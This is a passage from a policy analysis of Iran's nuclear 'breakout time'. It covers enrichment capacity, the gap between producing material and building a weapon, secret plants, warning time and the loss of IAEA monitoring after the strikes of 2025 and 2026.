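The figure for December 2020 is from the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The last two figures are estimates from a US State Department official and the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

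By Holdren's account, Iran had a total enrichment capacity of at least 60,000 SWU a year before the 2025 strikes. It needed perhaps 150 SWU to take enough 60 percent uranium to weapon grade, which would take less than a day with every machine running. Most of the official "week" was therefore presumably set-up time and an allowance for using only some of the machines.

It also meant that breakout time could barely fall further, however much uranium Iran added. In June 2022 Iran had 43.1 kg of uranium at 60 percent, slightly more than one significant quantity. Three years later it had ten times as much, enough for about nine weapons by the IAEA's measure. Over roughly the same period, the estimate fell only from "as little as one week" to "probably less than one week".

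Some analysts thought even a one-week estimate was too long. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that Iran no longer needed to enrich anything, because it could make a nuclear explosive from uranium at 60 percent. The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity gives them some support, since it covers all highly enriched uranium and not only weapon-grade. The State Department was estimating the time needed to produce weapon-grade uranium. The two estimates are consistent because they refer to different materials, which the paper's title doesn't make clear.

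### Why the old limits would no longer give a year

After 2021 the United States and Iran discussed returning to the deal. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and stored its new centrifuges, but State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time would still have been less than a year under the original limits, because Iran had learned how to run more advanced centrifuges.

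The original estimate assumed that Iran would rely mostly on IR-1 centrifuges during a breakout. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, noted in 2021 that Iran would probably have done so if it had no experience with better ones. Once its engineers had that experience, Iran could be expected to install better centrifuges partway through the breakout.

Suppose Iran started with the permitted 5,060 SWU a year and added another 5,000 SWU a year after three months. It would complete about 1,265 SWU in the first three months. The remaining 3,735 SWU would take four and a half months at the higher rate, for a total of seven and a half months instead of twelve. In both cases, inspectors would have found exactly the permitted machines and stock on the first day.

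Albright and Burkhard concluded from this that "what Iran takes apart, it can put back together quickly". They saw any new deal as a short-term fix and called for much tougher pressure on Iran instead. Their observation is sound, but limits would still have been useful, because lengthening breakout time from one week to most of a year would have been a large gain. Negotiators who wanted the full year back could also have asked for fewer machines or a smaller stock than in 2015, although Iran would have had less reason to agree.

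Pressure can't remove the knowledge either. The Arms Control Association says restrictions can slow the growth of Iran's wider nuclear expertise but can't undo it.

### Does breakout time measure weapons capability?

The Congressional Research Service concludes that "the breakout concept does not accurately measure Tehran's nuclear weapons capability". Its main reason is that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared plants, whereas the US government long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones.

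Another objection to breakout time is that it covers only one bomb. Breaking out would risk war, and the Arms Control Association thinks Iran is highly unlikely to take that risk for a single untested weapon. Working toward several would take longer and give other countries more time to notice. Albright and Burkhard estimated that in June 2022 Iran already had enough material for one weapon, and could have enough for a second within a month and a fifth after six months. An analyst who thinks Iran would want five weapons before revealing itself should use the six-month figure.

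Defenders of breakout time value it for a narrower purpose. The State Department official who called it a political yardstick also described it as "a useful analytic framework" for negotiating limits on enrichment. Negotiators had to weigh centrifuges against kilograms of uranium, and breakout time let them express both in the same unit. The Belfer Center also argues that producing nuclear material is the most fundamental constraint on Iran's ability to build a bomb, and inspectors can verify limits on it with much more confidence than limits on small-scale weapons research.

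This argument supports using breakout time to compare two sets of limits well, since many errors in the assumptions will affect both estimates similarly. It does little to justify treating the figure as a countdown to an Iranian bomb, as politicians and the press often have. The Congressional Research Service's judgment is right about that use.

### Losing the inputs

Since June 2025, nobody outside Iran has had reliable figures for the formula. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Israeli and American strikes that month destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Strikes hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

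The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, the day the strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent and 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20 percent. News reports often cite the first figure as if it were current. In its report of September 1, 2026, the IAEA said it could not establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

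In March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that more than half of Iran's highly enriched uranium was at Isfahan. His comments suggested that containers at the other two main sites were damaged or buried, according to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). Iran's foreign minister said the same month that the material was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. US intelligence also judged that Iran had not resumed enrichment. These statements are consistent with each other, but they are not a substitute for measuring the material.

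Enrichment capacity is just as uncertain. Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges before the strikes, and the number that survived is not public. The earlier estimate may also be too low. The IAEA had been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021, so Iran could have built machines that inspectors never counted.

Iran wouldn't need many centrifuges to make material for a bomb. Goldston calculated that a single group of 175 of its advanced IR-6 machines, starting from 60 percent enriched uranium, could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon in 25 days. Holdren calculated that if Iran could reach a quarter of its old uranium stock and use 1 percent of its old centrifuges, it could produce about 70 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent, more than two significant quantities, in four and a half months. If Iran had no working machines or could not get at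 the uranium, it would first have to rebuild a plant or dig out the containers, and that work would account for most of the estimated time. Holdren concluded in May 2026 that it was "impossible to say" how long Iran would need.

Officials and experts have still offered estimates. According to PISM, after the first strikes the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore its nuclear capabilities in three to four months, while the CIA thought a first warhead would take at least 12 to 24 months. These estimates have different endpoints, so they conflict less than they seem to. In March 2026 President Trump suggested that Iran had been two to four weeks from a nuclear weapon. Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026) offers a plausible explanation, which is that further enrichment would take weeks in a fully working Iranian complex. As far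 as outsiders could tell, Iran didn't have one by then. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, told the magazine that even with rebuilt plants, renewed enrichment would have taken months rather than weeks.

The latest reports, from November 2026, are no better. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since the June 2025 war, inspectors have visited only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Stephanie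 Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. As of early December 2026, any precise breakout time for Iran rests on guesses about both its uranium and its centrifuges. Letting inspectors back in would help but might not settle the matter quickly, because they would find it hard to know whether they had accounted for all the uranium. Miles Pomper, another nonproliferation specialist, told Scientific American in March that a team sent to remove the uranium would face this problem because the chain of custody had essentially been broken.

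## Adding the time to build and deliver a weapon

Even when its inputs are reliable, breakout time covers only the production of enriched uranium gas. To make a weapon from the gas, a state has to turn it into metal and shape it, settle on a design, make and assemble the other components, and decide whether to test the result. It also needs an aircraft or missile that can carry the weapon.

Estimates for these later stages are mostly expert judgments, because there are no inspectors' counts from which to calculate them. Writers in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, thought Iran would need several months to a year, and perhaps longer, to manufacture a weapon once it had the material. According to the Arms Control Association, a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce enough material but about two years to build a bomb.

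Producing the material has usually been the slowest part of a weapons program, but by June 2022 it had become the quickest part of Iran's (Al-Monitor, 2022). Most of the remaining time would therefore be spent on stages that breakout time excludes.

### Working in parallel or in sequence

A real program would fall somewhere between fully parallel and fully sequential work, because some of the weapon work can start at once and some has to wait for the material:

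**time to a weapon = the longer of (breakout time) and (weapon work that can start at once) + weapon work that has to wait**

The table assumes that weaponization takes a year in total. In the middle column, the work that has to wait takes a quarter of that year, which is an invented share.

| Breakout time | All in parallel | A quarter has to wait | All has to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 12 months | 12 months | 12¼ months |
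| 2 months | 12 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 4 years | 48 months | 51 months | 60 months |

The rows for two months and one year roughly match Iran before and after the 2015 deal. US intelligence assumed that Iran could enrich the uranium and work on weaponization in parallel. On that assumption, if weaponization would also have taken a year in 2013, the deal gave other countries more warning but did not lengthen Iran's time to a weapon. Before the deal, Iran could have done most of the weapon work in secret and started enriching to weapon grade only in the last two months. Under the deal's limits, it would have had to start enriching about a year ahead, in plants that inspectors visited.

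The four-year row applies to the states that Wohlstetter's team thought would first have to build a reprocessing plant. The team assumed such a state could do all the weapon work while it built the plant. Sagan objects that the team never explained how a state could make plutonium metal before the plant was running. He is right, but the correction is small. It adds three months if a quarter of the weapon work has to wait for the plant, and a year at most.

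### US estimates for Iran

American officials have given very different estimates of how long Iran would need to get a nuclear weapon, partly because they were timing different things. The table combines public statements with intelligence that officials described to reporters. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta's estimate is in St. Louis Jewish Light's *Panetta* (2012). The leaked estimates come from Lillis and Cohen's CNN story *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025), CBS News (2025), and Slattery, Landay and Banco's Reuters story *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (2026).

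| Date of estimate | Who gave it | Time | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2012 | Panetta | About 1 year, then possibly 1–2 more | A bomb, then a way to deliver it |
| 2015 | US intelligence | 1 year | Weaponization, in parallel with making the material |
| April 2022 | State Department official | About 1 year | Weaponization |
| March 2023 | General Milley | "Several months" | "An actual nuclear weapon" |
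| Before the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence, via Reuters | 3–6 months | Material and a bomb |
| June 2025 | US intelligence, via CNN | Up to 3 years | Producing a weapon and delivering it to a target |
| June 2025 | One US agency, via CBS | 3–8 months | A nuclear device |
| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence, via Reuters | 9–12 months | Material and a bomb |

The official told the Congressional Research Service that the 2022 estimate allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and reflected the "fastest reasonable path to overcome them". By 2025 the usual figure had still fallen to months.

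Iran may have made progress in between. The 2024 annual threat assessment from US intelligence stated that Iran was not undertaking the key work needed for a testable device, but other assessments from 2024 and 2025 left that statement out. The expected weapon had also changed. In February 2025, Sanger and Barnes reported in *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes* that a team of Iranian scientists was exploring an older type of design that would be too large for a ballistic missile. According to the New York Times' text of the story, this design could give Iran a weapon in months instead of a year or more, but only if the government decided to change course. The estimates therefore probably fell partly because the expected weapon was less ambitious.

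The two estimates leaked in June 2025 differ partly because they cover different steps. CNN's "up to three years" included delivery, and Lillis and Cohen noted in the same article that experts thought Iran could make a crude weapon within months. The three to eight months that CBS News reported was for a device alone, assuming no technical or logistical delays.

Reuters gives the most useful comparison, because it has the same endpoint before and after the strikes. US agencies had thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes of June 2025 they made it nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change that. (Iran Watch's summary of the story gives the earlier estimate as nine months, but the full text, which the Miami Herald reprinted, has three to six.)

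Reuters' sources said one reason for the lack of change was that the American strikes of 2026 had concentrated on conventional forces. Eric Brewer, the former intelligence official, also pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

Most of the extra six months is presumably time to recover the uranium and restore enrichment, since the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. If he is right, the delay could be longer than the agencies estimated.

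### Two quantities called "breakout time"

On the day Reuters published its story, Israel National News summarized it and put Iran's "breakout time" at nine months to a year, but Reuters had been describing the time Iran would need to produce a complete weapon. That time had roughly doubled or tripled. A reader who compared the new figure with the 2025 "breakout time" of about a week, which did not include building the weapon, would wrongly conclude that the strikes had made it forty or fifty times longer.

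An estimate of the time to produce a bomb can also be misreported as the time to produce the material for one. In January 2012 Panetta said Iran would probably need about a year "to be able to produce a bomb". The Jerusalem Post's *Panetta: Iran could produce a nuke within a year* quoted him correctly, but its subheading referred to Iran producing "material for bomb in one year".

Officials also blur the difference between having material for a weapon and having a weapon. In June 2025 General Michael Kurilla, head of US Central Command, said in a statement that Iran could make its first weapon-grade material in about a week and "up to ten nuclear weapons in three weeks". The second figure only makes sense as material for ten weapons, which is how CBS News reported it. Sherman (2025), who checked President Trump's claim that Iran was "weeks away" for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found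 that a reporter had asked the White House whether it meant the material or the weapon. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that after a decision by the supreme leader it would take "a couple of weeks to complete the production of that weapon". Every estimate in the table above is longer. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Sherman that Iran had been weeks from bomb-grade uranium for more than a year. He found this extremely worrying but said it was not the same as being weeks from a weapon.

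### A weapon as an industrial project

Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, tried to replace expert judgment with a schedule. They listed the tasks from refining uranium ore concentrate to final assembly, and estimated the time, labor, energy and money each would take at a normal and an expedited pace. They then used project-management methods to find the earliest date a state could finish. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines that date, so adding staff to any other task saves no time.

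Their model has 196 tasks and starts from a state that already has 120 metric tons of ore concentrate. According to Sagan's account, it gave these results:

| Starting point and pace | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ore concentrate, normal pace | Six weapons | 338 weeks (6½ years) |
| Ore concentrate, crash program | Six weapons | 260 weeks (5 years) |
| Prototype enrichment plant already in place | First weapon | 216 weeks (about 4 years) |

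A crash program saves less than a quarter of the time. The last row is also far above any of the US estimates for Iran, even though Harney and colleagues applied it to an Iran that left the NPT and raced for a bomb.

Sagan thinks the model could underestimate or overestimate the time needed. It assumes a well-run organization because it is based on American experience, and many governments would be slower. But it also reflects American practice during the Cold War, when weapons had to be safe and highly reliable. It allows 40 weeks to finalize the design, 24 weeks for one performance check and another 24 for a mock-up to test whether the weapon fits its delivery vehicle. A government in a hurry could cut much of this, especially with a simpler or purchased design. The model also assumes that the state has done no secret weapon work beforehand. Sagan finds it hard to say which bias is stronger.

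Those three tasks add up to 88 weeks. Even if all of them lay on the longest chain and a state skipped them, the total would fall only from 216 weeks to 128, or about two and a half years. Most of the gap between the model and the Iran estimates must have another cause, most likely the starting point. Iran had worked on a warhead until 2003, and by 2015 it had thousands of centrifuges instead of a prototype plant. Harney's figures are a better guide to a country that is starting now.

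### Choosing the endpoint

Changing the endpoint can alter the estimate for the same state on the same day by years. Kimball told Sherman that, as he understood the intelligence, Iran would need several months or more to make a device from bomb-grade uranium, and one to two years to make a small, light one. In 2022, Al-Monitor gave several months for a crude weapon and perhaps two years to mount one on a missile. Panetta had also allowed one to two years for delivery. These estimates agree well, but they probably all draw on US intelligence, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

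In *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Burkhard (2025) estimated that Iran could build a crude nuclear device in about six months. They described it as suitable for an underground test or for "crude delivery, but not missile delivery". That might be enough for a government that wanted to announce itself as a nuclear power, but not for one that wanted to threaten a distant city.

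Testing increases the amount of material needed. The Wisconsin Project argued in an older analysis that it made no sense for Iran to rush to build a single bomb, because the bomb would need a test and the test would use up all the material. The Arms Control Association adds that other countries would very likely detect a test.

A state that wants one weapon of a tested design therefore needs at least two significant quantities. Under the limits of the 2015 deal, enriching that much would have taken about two years instead of one. By June 2025 the extra material would have added little time, since on Kurilla's figures Iran could have enriched enough for ten weapons in three weeks.

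Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* uses an even larger endpoint. It assumes that Iran would want at least five warheads, which was the country's goal when it began weapons work decades ago.

Iran's aims may have changed since the reports of a cruder design. In July 2026 US intelligence assessed that Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader, was seeking a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). The nine to twelve months that Reuters reported was for building a bomb, with no mention of a missile. If the July assessment is right, the older estimates suggest that Iran would need another year or two to get the weapon its leader wants. It could still build and test a cruder weapon first.

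### Should weaponization count as nearly done?

Some analysts would ignore most of these estimates and treat a state with enough bomb material as if it almost had the bomb, mainly because weapon work is easy to hide. The Institute for Science and International Security has warned that Iran could do much of this work in great secrecy at military or underground sites, that it could prepare before it had any weapon-grade uranium, and that Western intelligence might miss the start. An earlier report from the institute, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*, suggested that outsiders might not detect weaponization until Iran tested a device. Michael Singh, a former State Department official, told PolitiFact that once Iran had the enriched uranium, it could move and hide it.

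Outsiders also cannot be sure how much of the weapon work Iran has already done. US intelligence and the IAEA hold that Iran halted its warhead program in 2003, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* argues that no evidence has emerged that the work stopped then.

In *Lessons from China*, Hui Zhang estimated that Iran could assemble its first bomb three to five weeks after obtaining enough weapon-grade uranium, possibly sooner. Zhang based this estimate on China, which assembled its first bomb within weeks of reaching that point. Adding a breakout time of one week would have put Iran four to six weeks from a bomb in early 2025.

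Albright and Burkhard replied that Zhang's figure holds only if every other component is finished before the uranium is ready, and that "no serious student of Iran's nuclear effort asserts that". Unlike Iran, China had extensive Russian help and could work without interruption. In their worst case, Iran works undetected for four months on everything except the uranium. After enriching enough uranium, it would then need at least twice as long as Zhang allowed, for a total of about six months.

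They also expected outsiders to notice when Iran diverted uranium from inspected sites, within a few weeks at worst and perhaps on the same day. If detection took three weeks and enrichment took one, other countries would have had at least four to eight weeks of warning by Albright and Burkhard's figures, but only one to three by Zhang's. Albright and Burkhard thought their interval was more than enough for a devastating Israeli military response.

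Their reply was the stronger argument in January 2025. Zhang's estimate of three to five weeks is a reasonable minimum for a planner who must assume the worst, but as a forecast it takes the disputed work for granted. Secrecy makes the weaponization time uncertain, but not necessarily short.

However, the reply depended on inspectors watching the uranium, which they have not been able to do since June 2025. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that US agencies believe Iranian personnel can still reach the stock at Isfahan through a narrow access point. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without large vehicles. The site is under constant surveillance, but if Iran removed some cylinders unseen, other countries could miss both the diversion and the weapon work.

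## Allowing for secret plants

Analysts calculate breakout time from the centrifuges and uranium that a state has declared. A government that wants a bomb may prefer to make the material in secret, which specialists call sneakout. The same formula applies to a secret plant, but outsiders don't know its capacity or its starting stock of uranium. They would also have to add the time needed to build the plant, and perhaps to obtain uranium and convert it into gas for the centrifuges. The one-year breakout time under the 2015 deal was an estimate for Iran's 5,060 known machines and did not cover any it might have hidden.

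A secret plant is usually the slower way to make bomb material, but inspectors watch the declared ones closely. According to a Washington Institute paper, outsiders would discover an attempted breakout in Iran's declared plants almost immediately. James Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, argued that governments understand this, and that those seeking nuclear weapons try to make them secretly instead of breaking out. The IAEA has found six countries in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear work that they were obliged to report, and none had tried to divert declared material while inspectors were watching it.

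North Korea only partly fits this rule. It expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month, and then separated plutonium from spent fuel that had been under IAEA seal. This was effectively a breakout, and it succeeded. Sneakout is still more common, but analysts can't ignore open breakout.

### Warning time

Other governments care less about how long an attempt takes than about how long they would have to respond. Warning time measures this:

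**warning time = time to success − time to detection**

Both times are measured from the start of the attempt. If the attempt is detected only after it succeeds, there is no warning. The first row of the table uses the deal's breakout time and Heinonen's estimate that inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks. The figures for the secret plant are invented.

| Route | Time to enough material | Time to detection | Warning time |
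| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared plants under the 2015 deal | 12 months | Half a month | 11½ months |
| Secret plant, found early | 24 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| Secret plant, found late | 24 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| Secret plant, not found in time | 24 months | More than 24 months | None |

The secret plant takes twice as long as the open route, but it gives outsiders only about a quarter as much warning if they find it late. Breakout time is therefore a good stand-in for warning time only when outsiders detect the work almost immediately. Even a short delay can use up the warning when breakout time is very short. In early 2025 Iran needed about a week to produce enough material for a bomb, so if outsiders had taken a week to notice, only the weapon work would have remained.

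Nobody knows in advance how long a secret plant will stay hidden, so analysts can at best estimate probabilities. Iran Watch, in an analysis written after the June 2025 strikes, assumes that the risk of detection depends on how conspicuous the work is and how long it lasts. On any day, an insider might talk or someone might make a mistake. If the chance of detection is *p* each month, the chance of staying hidden for *n* months is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The next table applies this formula to two secret routes, again with invented numbers.

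| Length of the secret route | Chance of detection each month | At least 6 months' warning | Under 6 months' warning | No warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 5 percent | 60 percent | 11 percent | 29 percent |
| 24 months | 10 percent | 85 percent | 7 percent | 8 percent |
| 8 months | 5 percent | 10 percent | 24 percent | 66 percent |
| 8 months | 10 percent | 19 percent | 38 percent | 43 percent |

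In this example, a state that shortens its secret route from 24 months to eight gains more than outsiders can offset by doubling their chance of finding it. The real risk of detection won't be constant, since digging a tunnel and buying equipment probably attract more attention than running a finished plant. But in general, a shorter route should still lower the chance of being found.

A stock of enriched uranium matters for sneakout as well as breakout because it shortens the time that a secret plant has to run. But the state must first remove the uranium from stores that inspectors visit, and they are likely to notice while inspections continue. Iran Watch thinks that in the near term Iran would probably use its surviving stock in a secret plant.

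### How secret plants came to light

Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 21 of the 31 countries in their dataset with enrichment or reprocessing plants had built at least one in secret. Using public records, they counted a plant as secret if the international community did not know it existed. The 21 presumably include wartime cases such as the United States, which had no treaty obligation to declare anything.

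Only ten of the 31 countries ever built nuclear weapons, so at least 11 of the 21 built a secret plant and never got a bomb, which is mildly reassuring. But the dataset includes only plants that someone eventually found, so the true number of countries could be higher than 21, and the data can't show what share of secret plants escape detection. Fuhrmann and Tkach thought that any plants they had missed were most likely recent ones in a state already under suspicion, and gave Iran as a possible example.

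Four well-known cases show how much luck and circumstance can matter:

| Program or plant | How outsiders learned of it | How long it had been secret | State of the work when exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's enrichment program | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, with help from a defector | About nine years | Not enough material for a bomb |
| Natanz, Iran | An Iranian exile group announced it in August 2002 | A year or more of construction | Unfinished |
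| Fordow, Iran | Iran declared it in September 2009, as Western governments prepared to expose it | About three years, though Western intelligence learned of it sooner | Unfinished |
| North Korea's enrichment program | The United States accused it in 2002; North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant in 2010 | Several years before the accusation, then eight more before outsiders saw a plant | Centrifuges installed and, according to North Korea, running |

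Iraq is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on inspections of declared sites. In the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret nuclear program. Inspectors got enough access to uncover the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by drawing up the additional protocol.

Detection looks more successful in Iran's case, but less so if the time to detection is measured from the start of the program rather than the start of the plant. Iran had been acquiring centrifuge technology since the 1980s, largely from the Khan network, and by August 2002 it was running a secret facility in Tehran. Four years later, despite having been exposed, it resumed tunneling into a mountain near Qom to build Fordow.

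North Korea shows that other governments can know about a nuclear program without knowing where it is or how far it has got. More generally, Eisenstadt (2015), in *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, says American intelligence has a strong record of detecting secret nuclear programs but has often misjudged their status, failed to locate key facilities or lost track of their suppliers. Estimating warning time requires knowing a program's status as well as its existence, because a government that learns of a plant but wrongly thinks it is two years from completion may wait too long to act.

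### Why Iran seemed likely to use secret plants

Iran's record supported the longstanding US view that it would more likely use secret plants than declared ones. *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (Acton, 2015) reports that Iran had failed to declare three of the four facilities where it enriched uranium. Acton also wrote that Iran would invite an American attack if it expelled inspectors and built a bomb openly, and that inspectors would almost certainly catch it quickly if it misused its declared plants while they were present. A small secret centrifuge plant would be harder to find and therefore harder to bomb.

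In 2014, before the deal, American negotiators were pressing Iran to cut its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges to a few thousand, and the talks were stuck. Acton suggested giving way somewhat on centrifuge numbers in return for more transparency, such as permission to take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place and to interview Iranian scientists without minders. On this view, by aiming for a one-year breakout time, the negotiators were bargaining mostly over the less likely route to a bomb.

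The final deal cut the centrifuges and added measures against secret plants too. Richard Nephew, in *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program*, explains how these were supposed to work. To keep a secret program separate from its inspected one, Iran would need its own supply of uranium, a plant to convert it, a source of centrifuges and a place to run them. The deal put monitoring on the supplies, so that Iran would have to hide several activities at once:

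| What a secret program needs | What the deal required | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium | Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or obtained | 25 years |
| Existing centrifuges | Continuous monitoring of the machines Iran had put into storage | 15 years |
| New centrifuges | Monitoring of key parts and the equipment for making them, plus access to production sites | 20 years |
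| Imported equipment | Approval of nuclear-related purchases through a single channel | Not comparable, since the rules covered several types of goods |
| A hidden site | Access to undeclared places under the additional protocol and a new dispute process | The additional protocol has no end date |

The purchasing channel also made suspicious purchases easier for intelligence agencies to judge. Before the deal, an agency might have spotted Iran buying a suspicious item but been unable to tell whether it was for a declared plant. Under the deal, any nuclear-related purchase outside the channel was itself a violation, and an agency that found one could pass the evidence to the IAEA.

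These measures got less attention than a dispute over access. If the IAEA suspected a hidden site and Iran refused to let inspectors in, the dispute process could last up to 24 days. Critics had wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", and JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) argued that the deal hindered inspectors from investigating suspected secret work. Heinonen pointed to the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. He said Iran completely renovated the building within two weeks of an IAEA request for access in 2003.

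Nephew replies that Iran had about six months to clean up, from February to August 2003, and inspectors still found traces of enriched uranium. Syria also tried to clean up the site of a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, and the IAEA found nuclear material there too. Acton thinks a perfect clean-up would take many months, if it is possible at all.

Nephew and Acton are more convincing where a plant has already handled uranium. Their evidence is weaker for an empty plant or a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, because inspectors would find no uranium traces there. Iran could also demolish a site. In 2004, when it faced evidence of undeclared work at a site called Lavisan, it razed the buildings and removed about three feet of topsoil. Satellite images showed the demolition, which made Iran look guilty but left inspectors little to sample. The more serious limit on access is that inspectors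 can't visit every building in a large country. They need a lead first, which the supply-chain monitoring was meant to provide.

Iran ended much of that monitoring long before the strikes. In 2021, for example, it ended the monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing. Breakout estimates didn't reflect the loss of monitoring because they included only machines in declared plants.

### Iran since June 2025

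The Isfahan enrichment plant is hard to classify. Iran declared its existence the day before the war of June 2025, but as of November 2026 inspectors did not know exactly where it was or what it contained. According to Reuters, the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see its design plans.

Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the bombing had targeted, though one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. Grossi thought the highly enriched uranium at Isfahan was in the same tunnels. If both beliefs are right, Iran may have a plant and its best starting material close together, in tunnels where satellite images can show only the entrances. The plant may equally be wrecked, or may never have had a working centrifuge.

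Inspectors regained some access after the first war. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that they had inspected many of the facilities that the June attacks had not affected. This conflicts with the Associated Press report that they have visited only the Bushehr power plant since that war, though the AP may have been describing the period since the second war began in February 2026. The two accounts don't conflict on the bombed sites, which inspectors have not entered at all.

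In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). China and Russia can veto any sanctions, so the step was largely symbolic. On November 16 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and its conditions were met. He suggested that requests for access might be a way to find out how well American weapons had worked.

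Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's worry about what inspectors might reveal to a future attacker isn't frivolous, but its reasons for keeping them out don't change how little outsiders can verify.

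**Nobody has verified that Iran has diverted any nuclear material.** In November 2026, Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move toward a weapon. In April, the Congressional Research Service noted that neither the US government nor the IAEA had publicly described any evidence that Iran was secretly producing bomb material. But the IAEA can't rule out diversion, because it can't check whether the uranium is still where it was.

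Iran Watch considers any future attempt more likely than ever to take place at secret sites, after the attacks on the known ones. Both terms in the warning-time formula are unknown for such an attempt. The time to success depends on machines that nobody has counted. The time to detection used to depend partly on inspectors noticing missing uranium, but now depends almost entirely on intelligence.

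### Is detection good enough to deter?

The case for deterrence is that a government considering a secret plant can't be sure it would stay secret. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) points out that a state can never know whether someone inside a secret program has given it away. Nephew thinks this would have deterred Iran under the deal, particularly since a secret plant was one of the things most likely to provoke an Israeli strike. American and IAEA officials said before and after the deal took effect that they could detect an attempt in either declared or secret facilities. A US intelligence spokesperson expressed similar confidence in August 2024. The strikes of June 2025 showed how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran's program.

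Skeptics can accept much of this and still object to relying on a breakout estimate. A one-year estimate covers only the route that inspectors already watch, but it can be mistaken for a promise of a year's warning. Tight limits on declared plants may even make a secret plant more attractive. The officials' confidence is also hard to test, because a plant that they never found isn't recorded as a failure. Even Acton, who defended the deal, warned that small centrifuge plants are difficult to detect and that there was "no guarantee of success".

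The deterrence argument was reasonably strong while the deal's monitoring was in place, because Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain, and any one part could have exposed the rest. The argument is much weaker now because Iran has had years to make centrifuges unobserved and inspectors can't tell whether any of its uranium is missing. Deterrence also works only if a government expects to be better off not cheating. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, although US intelligence had publicly judged that year that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Iranian leaders who expect further attacks whatever they do have less reason to fear being caught, though they still have reason to doubt that they could finish a weapon in time.

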